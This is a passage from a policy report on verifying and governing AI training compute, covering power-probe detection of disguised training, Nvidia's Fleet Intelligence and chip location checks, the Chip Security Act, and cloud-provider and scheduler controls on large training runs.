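Kimpson also tested three classifiers that learn from recordings what training looks like. One used recordings of the same H200, including declared work, ordinary training and disguises other than the one under test. The other two used Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings, one with their disguised traces and one without. The table shows how the detectors did on the disguised run most similar to declared work, and how often they wrongly flagged inference.

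| Detector | Disguised run detected | Text generation wrongly flagged | Prompt reading wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | 100% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Classifier built on the same GPU | 100% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Classifier from the earlier recordings, without disguises | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Classifier from the earlier recordings, with disguises | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The prompt-reading figures for the signature check and the classifier built on the same GPU are probably too low, because both detectors had those recordings among their examples. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Gargiulo and Kulp, because Kimpson sampled the current more slowly and his version of their classifier was 91% accurate on their recordings instead of 97%. Still, adding examples of disguises allowed the classifier to detect the hidden run but also made it label all prompt reading as training, an error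 that a verifier would have missed if it had tested the classifier only on text generation.

The classifier built on the same GPU did nearly as well as the signature check, so the main benefit of the signature check is that a verifier can build it without examples of training. However, the verifier needs a recording of every permitted workload. The verifier could instead prepare a classifier in its own laboratory before it had access to the operator's data centre, but that classifier might not work well on the operator's chips or software.

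A classifier's alarm means that the work resembles training, while the signature check's alarm means only that the work does not resemble anything the operator declared. During undeclared work unrelated to AI, the signature check was in alarm 99.8% of the time, and the classifier built on the same GPU raised no alarms. The signature check also flagged a job that went through the steps of training but discarded every update, so its alarm does not prove that the operator trained a model. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

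This would be impractical for a cloud provider whose customers can run whatever they like. It makes more sense for a data centre that an agreement restricts to serving a few known models, because the operator could declare each one and running anything else would break the agreement. Even there, each new model or software change might require another recording. Kimpson did not test how quickly the number of recordings would grow.

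With either approach, a GPU that only generates attempts for a reinforcement learning run would probably still appear to be running ordinary inference.

### From one GPU to a data centre

Both probe studies used a single H200, and neither recorded a job spread over several chips. Kimpson's model was about 6,000 times smaller than a trillion-parameter model. As with the NVML classifier, the results might not hold for a large run, and they could differ on other types of chip. Kimpson did not let the operator adapt its disguises to the monitor, and he did not test the LoRA disguise that had caused Gargiulo and Kulp the most trouble.

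A probe on one GPU cannot measure the size of a run either. The chips in a run usually finish each step together, so probes on many GPUs might show which ones were working on the same model. Neither study tried this. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) instead considers a meter outside the chips that measures a whole data centre's load, and looks for the rhythm of training among other workloads. It uses simulated power traces, so the method still needs to be tested in a real data centre.

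Fitting a probe to every GPU in a 30,000-GPU cluster would be a large project. At the rate Kimpson used, about 200,000 two-byte readings per second per probe, the probes would produce roughly a petabyte of data per day. The verifier would probably have to process the readings next to the chips and keep only the results.

The verifier would also need physical access to install the probes, and a way to stop the operator from interfering with them. Gargiulo and Kulp expect this to require tamper-resistant equipment and probably continuous on-site monitoring. Kimpson's probe also missed the current that reaches the GPU through its PCIe slot, so a complete system would need to measure that too. The timed tests avoid this work because the verifier can run them remotely, but the operator controls the hardware that produces the answers.

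Operators may object to the probes because the same kind of signal can expose trade secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that used physical signals to recover the structure and weights of neural networks. A probe that takes fewer readings per second might reveal less, and their results suggest that 38,000 per second could be enough to recognise training. A government would still want to know what else a rival could learn from those readings before allowing them to leave the site.

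Recognising training is also easier than measuring how much computation a chip has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work would be consistent with the readings of a perfect power meter. The same amount of energy could support very different amounts of computation, because the energy used by each operation varies. On an A100, operations in the most energy-intensive number format used about 13.5 times as much energy as those in the least energy-intensive. Within a format, the values in the matrices could change the energy by almost a factor of two.

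In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do at full speed in its declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. This upper limit assumes the operator has every advantage at once, so an actual schedule might not reach it. But Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%.

The limit on hidden compute falls to 5.9% under the strictest conditions considered, which include letting the verifier re-run the declared work. That is a large improvement, but the operator of a big cluster could still hide a substantial run. If the same percentage applied to 30,000 H100s, the hidden share of their peak capacity could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 66 days.

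## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

Researchers have tried the current probes and timed tests on only a few GPUs, but Nvidia already has a monitoring agent on more than 100,000. The agent is part of a service called Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia built to help data centres find failing chips. In November 2026 Nvidia began to make the agent part of the enforcement of US export controls, and it now also presents the service as a way to show US officials that exported chips are still where they are supposed to be.

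A fleet of 100,000 chips would fill a little more than three of the 30,000-chip clusters used as an example so far. It equals about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's data.

### From optional software to a requirement

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves. The name on its early-access page was Nvidia GPU Health. Nvidia made it generally available in May 2026, free to owners, operators and tenants of its data-centre GPUs.

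Fleet Intelligence was optional at first, but by November cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol in it before they could become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relies on a Bloomberg report. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, so few companies that depend on those chips would want to refuse.

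On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. Its stated reason, quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, is that customers can "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security, is the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no starting date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it disclosed no penalty for providers that do not comply.

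The motive is chip smuggling. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025). A shell company legally imports the chips into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. A *Financial Times* investigation found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China over three months.

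The case that did most to draw Congress's attention involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that denies wrongdoing. The research group C4ADS linked it to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that US and Singaporean officials checked its premises in June 2025 and that Nvidia stopped selling to it the same month. Separately, Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. Their maker, Gigabyte, confirmed that the original customer was in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

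An inspection shows only where chips were on the day of the visit. The smuggler in CNAS's example installed 2,400 chips in a Malaysian data centre for the inspectors and then moved them. If each server had to report every day, someone could at least notice when the reports stopped.

### What the agent reads and sends

The Fleet Intelligence agent runs on the host and takes many of its readings from DCGM, the Nvidia service that data centres already use for telemetry. It monitors each GPU's power, temperature, clock speeds, utilisation, memory and error codes. It also monitors the server's processor, disks and network, and records the versions of the drivers and other software. Nvidia (2026) says the agent uses under 100 megabytes of memory and less than 1% of the processor's time.

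Nvidia publishes the agent's code under the Apache 2.0 licence, so customers can confirm that the agent collects only what Nvidia claims. The agent sends its readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and outsiders can't inspect that service's code in the same way. The service shows customers their readings on a dashboard and keeps them for 365 days by default. Nvidia also gathers anonymous data about faults from all its customers to predict which parts will fail.

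Nvidia's *Architecture* lists both remote export and export to a local file as optional, so an operator could run the agent and keep every reading on its own machines. The new requirement presumably rules this out for neoclouds, but Nvidia has not explained how. Nvidia has also not described any direct feed to the government, and its wording suggests that the customer produces the evidence when BIS asks for it. Since version 1.5, customers have been able to request an inventory report as a PDF with Nvidia's digital signature, according to the release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*. The signature lets an auditor confirm that nobody edited the report after Nvidia issued it, but not that the data in the report was accurate to begin with.

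Attestation provides some of that assurance. Once a day, or on demand, the agent collects signed measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration. It sends them to a separate Nvidia service, which compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. This makes it hard to report a chip that doesn't exist or to claim another chip's identity. But Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only for the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It monitors the older A100 and H100 without attesting them, although the H100 has the hardware for attestation. C4ADS found both of these older models on smuggling routes through Southeast Asia.

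For those older chips, an auditor has to rely on the serial numbers in the inventory. Even an inventory reported honestly can contain mistakes. Nvidia's release notes for version 1.3, for example, mention a bug that gave several GB200 chips the same serial number.

The agent only reads data and cannot stop a chip. Nvidia told CNBC, in a report that Vietnam Star republished, that it has no way to control or act on a registered machine. Its power over a customer that breaks the rules is commercial, since it can refuse to supply more chips. Under offline licensing, the chips that customer already owned would stop working.

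Fleet Intelligence also does not show what anyone is training. Nvidia's list of what customers can retrieve from the service includes servers, their groups and zones, their health, alerts, events, and reports on inventory and errors, but not models, training jobs or total operations. The service works the same way whichever scheduler the data centre uses, so it does not need the job records that would show which GPUs are working on the same run.

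### Whether the tool includes location

Early reports disagreed about whether Nvidia's software could locate a chip. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in, and had demonstrated it privately. In The Standard's version of the story, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, an Nvidia official said the software would do this using the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. But Nvidia's own announcement the same week did not mention a location check, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* noted that the company had not formally confirmed that the software could locate a chip.

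The disagreement arose because "location" can mean either a label that the customer types in or a measurement. The software had location labels from the start. Nvidia's announcement described "compute zones", groups of servers in the same place, and CNBC noticed that a screenshot showed a machine's location and internet address. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London pointed out that Nvidia had not specified whether the location came from the customer, the network or somewhere else.

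Nvidia's later instructions answer part of his question. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, every new server appears as "Unassigned" until the customer puts it in a zone, such as a data centre, state or country. The agent has managed zones since version 1.4.1, but the enrolment instructions still treat the zone as Nvidia metadata that the operator may add or leave out. A smuggler could apparently label a server in Shenzhen as "Malaysia". The server's internet address is slightly better evidence of its location, but an operator can disguise it by sending traffic through a machine in another country.

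Nvidia's release notes up to version 1.6 don't list a location check based on signal delay, but by 30 November 2026 the company was promoting the tool as a way to verify location. So the tool does cover location, and the early report of a location feature was right about Nvidia's intentions, but Nvidia has not published a method that an outsider could test. If the audits rely on zones and internet addresses, they will catch careless operators but miss the smugglers who prompted the requirement.

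### Distance from signal delay

A measurement would be more convincing because no signal travels faster than light. Suppose the verifier has a server at a known place, which specialists call a landmark. The landmark sends a chip a fresh random number to sign, as in attestation, and times the reply. If t is the time for the whole exchange and c is the speed of light, the distance to the chip is at most

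d = c × t / 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request was sent, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way on average, so the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to roughly 1,000 km. A cautious verifier would use the larger figure, because radio links are faster than fibre.

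The operator can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so it can make a chip seem farther from the landmark but not closer. An operator in Shenzhen could set up a relay computer next to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur to receive the random number, but that computer would still have to send the number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature. The distance is about 2,500 km each way, so the reply would take at least 17 milliseconds. To fake a closer location, the operator would need to extract the key from the chip and keep a copy near the landmark.

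This method uses a signed reply, unlike an ordinary ping, in which a computer only confirms that it received a message. An unsigned reply could come from any computer at the right address. The Register, quoted in Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*, understood Nvidia's method to be little more than a ping compared with a table of expected times. Reuters reported that Nvidia's version would use the chip's confidential computing features, which suggests that the chip would sign its replies, but Nvidia has not confirmed this in its documentation.

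The reply time needed to rule out China depends on how far the landmark is from China. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Kuala Lumpur, is roughly 1,900 km away, so a 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur, which puts the chip within 1,500 km, rules out China. The Chinese border is only about 800 km from Bangkok, so a reply to a landmark there would have to arrive within about 5 milliseconds. Indirect cable routes, network equipment and the time the chip needs to compute a signature all add delay, which can prevent an honest operator from proving that its chip is outside China. An extra 4 milliseconds would raise the limit around Kuala Lumpur from 1,500 to 2,100 km, far enough to include Hainan, and the verifier could then no longer exclude China even if the chip was very close to the landmark.

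Reliable checks therefore need many landmarks close to data centres. IAPS estimates that a worldwide scheme would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, plus less than $1 million for the firmware update. These costs are small compared with the trade the scheme is meant to prevent. Researchers have already demonstrated the method on H100s, using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks.

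It is harder to decide what to do about a chip that stops reporting, which may be on its way to China or switched off for repairs. Fleet Intelligence records when each agent last checked in, but an owner can uninstall the agent, and the service cannot make the chip report again. A regulator would need a limit on how long a chip may go without reporting, and inspectors to visit when that time runs out.

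A customer in a restricted country may also use chips located in a permitted one. For example, a Chinese company can rent GPUs in Malaysia without importing anything. The Commerce Department tried to stop this with a remote-access rule in November 2026.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal duty rather than a condition set by the supplier. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, sponsored a matching House bill. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-checking mechanism on exported advanced AI chips to help prevent their diversion to countries such as China. The 2025 version allowed 180 days to carry out this requirement. Manufacturers would have to report credible information about diverted chips, and the department would study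 further safeguards.

Critics of that deadline pointed out that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. James Petrie, whose licensing designs appear earlier, replied that Nvidia's chips already contain the key they would need to sign their responses. He is right if the department accepts a software or firmware update, which IAPS thought could take as little as six months. Adding a new circuit, if the department required one, would take much longer.

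The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which would let it become law without its own floor vote. The Senate's version of the defence bill included it, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November. The House had passed a version with no comparable provisions, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026), so the outcome depended on negotiations between the two chambers.

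The sponsors succeeded in those negotiations on 3 December 2026, when Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the necessary leaders to approve adding the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the final package. He did so shortly before opening a televised hearing at which senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the company's compliance with export controls. Eastland reported the agreement for Bloomberg the next day in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill before the Act could become law. It has passed one every year for half a century, so this one will probably pass too.

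Eastland describes the required mechanism as "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If the department accepts inventory software in which the operator supplies the location, something like the current Fleet Intelligence could satisfy the law. If it requires signed replies to landmarks, a smuggler would have to break into the chip to fake its location. The reported provisions don't require a chip to disclose its workload or limit what anyone trains on it.

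The sponsors mainly cite national security. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, claims that China's AI capabilities still depend heavily on American technology and smuggled chips. Foster wrote in November 2026 that it was time to get the bill "across the finish line". The Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them by then, though its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location verification.

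The chip industry opposed the bill. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked Congress to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements and to review their feasibility first. An industry group that includes Nvidia called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. After the December hearing, Nvidia promoted Fleet Intelligence as new technology for the same purpose. That weakens the feasibility objection, although a product that works for willing customers may not work on unwilling ones.

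### Back doors and kill switches

Nvidia's deeper objection is to back doors, which are hidden ways around a product's security, and kill switches, which let someone else turn the product off. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that any such feature would be a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He compared such a feature to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, and cited the Clipper chip as a precedent. He accepted diagnostic and monitoring software if the customer knows about it and consents.

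Reber was writing for two governments, one of them China's. The week before, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. *Nvidia warns of disaster* reports that the regulator claimed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied it. Chinese officials later stopped local companies from buying Nvidia's products, according to CNBC.

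Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) points out that the American bill would not require a kill switch. Critics worry more about the further safeguards that the bill directs the government to study, including ways to stop unauthorised use. They fear that once chips have to report their location, more intrusive controls will follow.

Reber's case against remote shutdown is strong, and anyone who proposes offline licensing has to answer it, but it is much weaker against location checks. A chip's signed reply to a landmark discloses its identity and its maximum distance from the landmark, needs no secret access, and leaves the owner in control of the machine. A customer can also read the agent's code before installing it.

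Consent is the more awkward point for Nvidia. In 2025, Reber defended "optional software features, controlled by the user", but a neocloud in Singapore that has to run Fleet Intelligence to do business with Nvidia has little choice. None of this is evidence of a back door, but Nvidia changed the terms of this software within twelve months, so a foreign regulator may reasonably doubt its assurances about what its software will do next year. Trade groups and Nvidia have warned that such doubts could reduce American companies' sales, and buyers who want to avoid tracking may turn to Huawei as its chips improve.

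### What a usage monitor would need

Olejnik suggested in 2025 that Fleet Intelligence could reveal usage that differs from what a customer has declared. The software appears to collect seven of the nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses, all except the two for PCIe traffic. Storing a year of all nine readings from 100,000 GPUs would take only about 113 terabytes.

The agent might have to report more often. The classifier needs a reading every second, and an agent that reported once a minute would leave half of the classifier's 30-second windows empty. Nvidia would also have to run the classifier on the data, which it could do in its own cloud without changing the customer's machines. Both changes would be ordinary software updates.

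Measuring a training run would also require identifying which GPUs were working together. The agent already monitors NVLink and the InfiniBand network between servers. Those readings might show which groups of machines become busy at the same moments, and the provider's scheduler could supply the remaining information. Nvidia would then have detailed information about the business of its customers, some of which compete with one another. Many customers would object even if a government promised to look only at runs above a threshold.

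A dishonest operator would be a bigger problem than an unwilling one. Fleet Intelligence's attestation does not cover the power and utilisation figures, and the agent's code is public, so an operator could easily build a copy that sends false figures. A location check does not depend on these figures, because the chip would sign the reply and the landmark would measure the delay. Usage data would need the hardware guarantees that Rahman and Tajdari list before it could be trusted.

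The requirement applies to neoclouds outside the United States, because officials expect smuggling there. A rule about large training runs would also have to cover the American developers and cloud companies that own far more chips and have no export licence at stake when they use them at home.

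## Controls on whole training runs at the cluster and the cloud provider

Fleet Intelligence reports on one server at a time, but enforcing a rule about a training run requires adding up the work of thousands of chips and being able to stop them. The lowest level where this is possible today is the cluster's job scheduler. The operator controls the scheduler, so an outsider who wants a record that the developer did not write usually has to get it from a cloud provider. That record is incomplete if the developer splits the run among several providers.

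### From one process to a registry

The table compares the levels at which a government could apply a rule about a training run. Entries are based on existing equipment unless they mention new firmware. The registry in the last row does not exist yet.

| Level | Information available | Information missing | What someone could stop there | Whom an outsider must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process on one GPU | Running time, memory and utilisation of one program | Purpose of the work, and the other processes in the run | That process | The operator |
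| Chip | Power, activity counters and firmware version; with new firmware, hashes of the weights | Which other chips took part, unless the chips exchange logs | That chip, if new firmware makes it need a licence | The manufacturer, and whoever guards the chip |
| Host | Readings from about eight GPUs and the programs using them | The other servers in the run | Programs on that server | The operator, or the provider if it controls the host |
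| Cluster scheduler | Account, chips and duration of each job | Purpose of the job, and any work started without the scheduler | A whole job | The operator |
| Data centre | Total power, number of chips and outside traffic | Which model used the power, and work at other sites | Everything in the building | The site's owner, or resident inspectors |
| Cloud provider | Each customer's identity, payments and chip-hours at all the provider's sites | Content of the work, and the customer's use of other providers | A customer's access | The provider |
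| Registry across providers | Each customer's total at all reporting providers | Providers that do not report, and customers with several names | Nothing directly, but it can alert a regulator | The registry and every provider that reports |

Monitoring at a higher level, such as the cloud provider instead of the chip, gives a more complete total of the computing used but less detail about the computation. Enforcement also becomes less precise, since cutting the power to a data centre would stop a training run but also every other customer's work in the building. A regulator would probably combine levels, using the provider's totals to choose which customers to question, the scheduler's record to find the job, and telemetry from a sample of the job's chips to check the customer's answer.

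### One account for each run

A large training job can't start until all its chips are free, because they have to exchange results from the first step. The scheduler therefore reserves thousands of chips together and records them under one job number. In the 30,000-chip example, that record includes how many chips worked together, which no chip's own counters can measure.

The scheduler can also enforce a limit. Slurm already lets an administrator give an account a budget of GPU-minutes and refuse its jobs once the budget runs out. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, so a budget of 60 million chip-hours would stop it at roughly 86% of its planned size. A developer could get around a cap on each chip by using more chips, but that would exhaust this budget sooner.

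The budget has to carry over when training restarts, because each restart appears as a new job that may be well below the limit. The scheduler could require every job to declare the checkpoint it starts from, and record a hash of that file and of each checkpoint the job saves. When a job starts from a known checkpoint, the scheduler would add the chip-hours already spent on that checkpoint to the job's total. This is a cruder version of the FLOP totals that FlexHEG processors would send along with the weights. It is also easier to evade, because changing one bit of a checkpoint gives it a new hash that matches no record. The scheduler would therefore have to treat any large file of unknown origin as a possible checkpoint from an earlier run.

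These controls don't restrain an operator that edits the scheduler's database, or that logs in to the servers and starts the program by hand. An outsider could trust the record more if the scheduler added a hash of the previous entry to each new one and sent the latest hash to the verifier every hour. The operator could then no longer rewrite last month's entries unnoticed, though it could still enter false ones from the start. Attestation of the scheduler's server would show that it ran the agreed software, but not that every job went through the scheduler.

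The verifier has to account for every chip at every hour to find work started outside the scheduler. A cluster of 30,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours a day, and the log should assign each one to a job, repairs or idle time. The verifier can then compare the idle hours with readings from a power meter or the network switches. If the log lists 5,000 chips as idle while the building draws full power, the log is wrong. This check works only if the verifier knows how many chips the site has, which requires a chip registry or a physical count. The check also doesn't confirm the purpose of each job, so the verifier would still need to test some jobs with weight snapshots or current probes.

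Rented clusters often have two schedulers. The provider's software assigns servers to the customer, and the customer runs its own scheduler, such as Slurm or Kubernetes, on them. The provider therefore has an independent record of how many chips the customer held and for how long (for example, 30,000 chips for 97 days), but no record of how the customer divided them among jobs.

### Cloud providers as intermediaries

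Governments already make private companies check their customers. Airlines must verify passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding to people who break certain rules, and banks have similar duties to prevent money laundering. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same role for compute providers, meaning any company that makes large amounts of computing power available for AI.

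They describe four roles for a cloud provider. As a securer, it protects models and data from theft. As a record keeper, it stores high-level information, such as each customer's compute use, that investigators can consult after an incident. As a verifier, it checks the customer's identity and claims about a workload, for example that a training run stayed below a reporting threshold. As an enforcer, it restricts or refuses access, for example when a developer lacks a required licence.

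Record keeping needs the least new work because it can draw on providers' billing and maintenance records. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably use these records to distinguish large-scale training from inference and to estimate how much compute a workload used. They do not think a provider can check what kind of data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. With more research, confidential computing might let customers prove such facts without revealing their code and data.

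In 2024 there was some evidence that usage data could identify a workload, though not under realistic conditions. Much of it came from monitoring logs of the MIT Supercloud, a university cluster, which researchers had published in 2021. Participants in a challenge based on these logs used a job's processor and GPU readings to identify which neural network it was training, and Weiss and colleagues reported an accuracy above 95% in 2022. But every labelled job was deep learning, so the challenge didn't test whether classifiers could tell training from other work. Nobody had disguised the jobs either. Rahman and Tajdari have since used NVML readings to test both other kinds of work and disguised jobs, and their results are now the better guide to what a provider could detect.

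Using providers has advantages even without classifiers. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) compare renting out chips with exporting them. An exporter has little control over who uses a chip, or for what, after selling it. A cloud provider sells only temporary access, knows how much each customer uses, and can withdraw access at any time. Offline licensing would give similar control over exported chips, but manufacturers would first have to change the firmware.

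A provider may not want to use this control against an important customer. Heim and colleagues note that many leading AI companies either are large cloud providers or have close partnerships with them, such as OpenAI's with Microsoft. A provider that earns billions from a developer, or owns part of it, is a poor source of independent reports about it. An auditor could compare the provider's records with manufacturers' sales and with electricity bills. This would reveal a large amount of compute missing from the records, but not a false description of what a customer did with the compute.

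### Chip-hours as an early warning

Heim and Egan want providers to verify the identity of customers whose compute use passes a high threshold, as banks do under "know your customer" (KYC) rules. Providers would also report customers approaching the threshold. The chip-hour is the practical unit for these reports, since providers bill by time.

Converting a legal threshold into chip-hours requires assumptions about how customers use the chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 69 million H100-hours at the 40% rate used above, 28 million at the chip's full 16-bit speed, and 14 million at its full 8-bit speed. A provider that cannot tell which applies would have to question customers when they reach 14 million H100-hours to be sure of catching every such run. If it wanted a warning at a tenth of the legal threshold, it would have to ask at 1.4 million, which a customer with 1,950 H100s would reach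 in a month. Hours on newer chips also have to be converted into H100-hours. By the performance measure that US export controls use, one hour on Nvidia's B200 counts as about 2.3 hours on an H100.

Many customers who only run inference will exceed the lower figure, so a warning is grounds for questioning a customer but not for refusing service. Still, probably few enough customers will exceed it for a provider to contact each one, and investigators can check the customers' explanations against the telemetry.

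Heim and Egan also recommend monitoring compute use below the threshold. Providers would tell the Commerce Department every six months how much compute they had contracted to each region. A sudden rise in small jobs from one country could mean that its developers were splitting their training runs, or that they had sent small jobs abroad to free their own chips for training. Regional totals cannot identify the developer, but they contain little that customers need to keep secret.

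### A run divided among four providers

Suppose a developer splits the 10^26 FLOP run equally over four providers. Each provider supplies 7,500 chips for 97 days and records 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the law requires a report only above 10^26 FLOP, none of the providers has to file one, and each may believe that its customer trained a much smaller model. Under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, all four records would exceed the limit, and the developer would need at least ten providers to avoid that. Dividing work this way is called structuring, a term borrowed from banking, where people break up large deposits to stay below a reporting limit.

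Structuring doesn't require four companies. A developer could open several accounts with one provider through subsidiaries, or pause training at one provider and move the weights to the next. It could also combine its own chips with rented ones. If it owned 20,000 of the 30,000 chips, the provider of the other 10,000 would have a record of only 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

To expose a run split across providers, a shared record would have to identify each customer, and the person or company that ultimately controls it, in the same way at every provider. Providers would also have to report computing use in the same unit, with the type of chip and the dates, and over a long enough period that a developer could not avoid detection by spreading the run over two years. Resale would need separate treatment because when a small cloud company rents chips from a large one and rents them out again, both would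 report the same chip-hours, and the record would count them twice.

Providers may be unwilling to show one another their customer lists, and competition law may forbid it. Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method of finding the entries that two lists share without revealing the others. In one common version, each provider scrambles its customers' identifiers with a secret key and sends them to the other, which scrambles them again with its own key. The order of scrambling doesn't matter, so a customer on both lists produces the same final value, while the rest look like random numbers. Each provider would enter only customers near the threshold and learn only which of them also used a lot of compute elsewhere.

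The method finds only exact matches, so two subsidiaries with different identifiers would not match unless both providers had recorded the same parent company. It also identifies the shared customer without adding up its compute. Adding it up would take a further cryptographic step or a report to the government. Heim and Egan mention one-way reports from industry to government as a way to limit the competition problem. Such reports would be simpler, but they would give the government a list of the largest AI customers and their compute use.

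Even a correct total does not show that the work belonged to one run. A company running chatbots on four clouds could easily exceed 10^26 FLOP without training anything. The best additional evidence is probably the traffic between providers, because a training run split across them needs communication between its parts. That need is a good reason to agree with Seferis and Fist, who argued in 2025 that regulators could probably detect structuring.

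In the earlier example of a trillion-parameter model, each exchange of weights involves 2 terabytes of data. If the four groups of chips average their results in a ring every 100 steps, each provider sends out 3 terabytes per exchange. The run has about 840,000 steps, so each provider sends out about 25 petabytes over about 8,400 exchanges. Encryption would hide the content of this traffic, but not its volume, destination or regular bursts. Providers that charge for outgoing data would also record the total on an invoice.

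A careful developer could reduce this traffic by exchanging results every 500 steps and compressing them tenfold. The total would fall to 500 terabytes per provider, which might pass for backups, though both changes may make the model worse. The developer could also hide the destination by sending the data through an intermediary. A split run is still harder to hide than the four separate totals suggest, but a registry that recorded only chip-hours would miss most of the evidence.

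### Cloud reporting under the 2023 order

Executive Order 14110 came close to making US cloud providers record keepers. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules under which they would report any foreign customer that used their services to train a large model capable of aiding malicious cyber activity. The initial definition covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rules would also require foreign resellers of US cloud services to identify their customers.

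In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run a programme for identifying foreign account holders, according to a summary in the National Law Review. They would have had to collect each account holder's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses, and identify anyone who owned at least 25% of a customer or exercised substantial control over it. A registry could use these ownership records to link subsidiaries that had split a training run between them.

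The order relied on developers' own reports for domestic customers. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to record these customers too, once their use reached frontier scale.

Infrastructure companies objected to the proposed rule. The i2Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized hosting and cloud businesses, had "grave concerns" about the rule's effects on companies and internet users. The think tank ITIF agreed with the aim of keeping foreign attackers off American clouds, but argued in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that collecting and sharing customer information would create new privacy risks and make American providers less competitive.

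These objections are stronger against the identification duty than against the reporting of training runs. The identification duty would have covered even foreign customers renting a single small server, while only a handful of companies in the world could have triggered the reporting duty. Heim and Egan's proposal to check identities only above a compute threshold would have avoided most of the burden. The dispute was unresolved when the order ended in January 2025, before Commerce had finalized the cloud rule.

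### The remote-access rule of November 2026

In November 2026, the Commerce Department turned to cloud computing again, announcing an interim final rule aimed at stopping Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips abroad (BIS, 2026). BIS filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

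The rule requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to companies based in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). TPP is a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s, each with a TPP of 15,832, exceed the limit.

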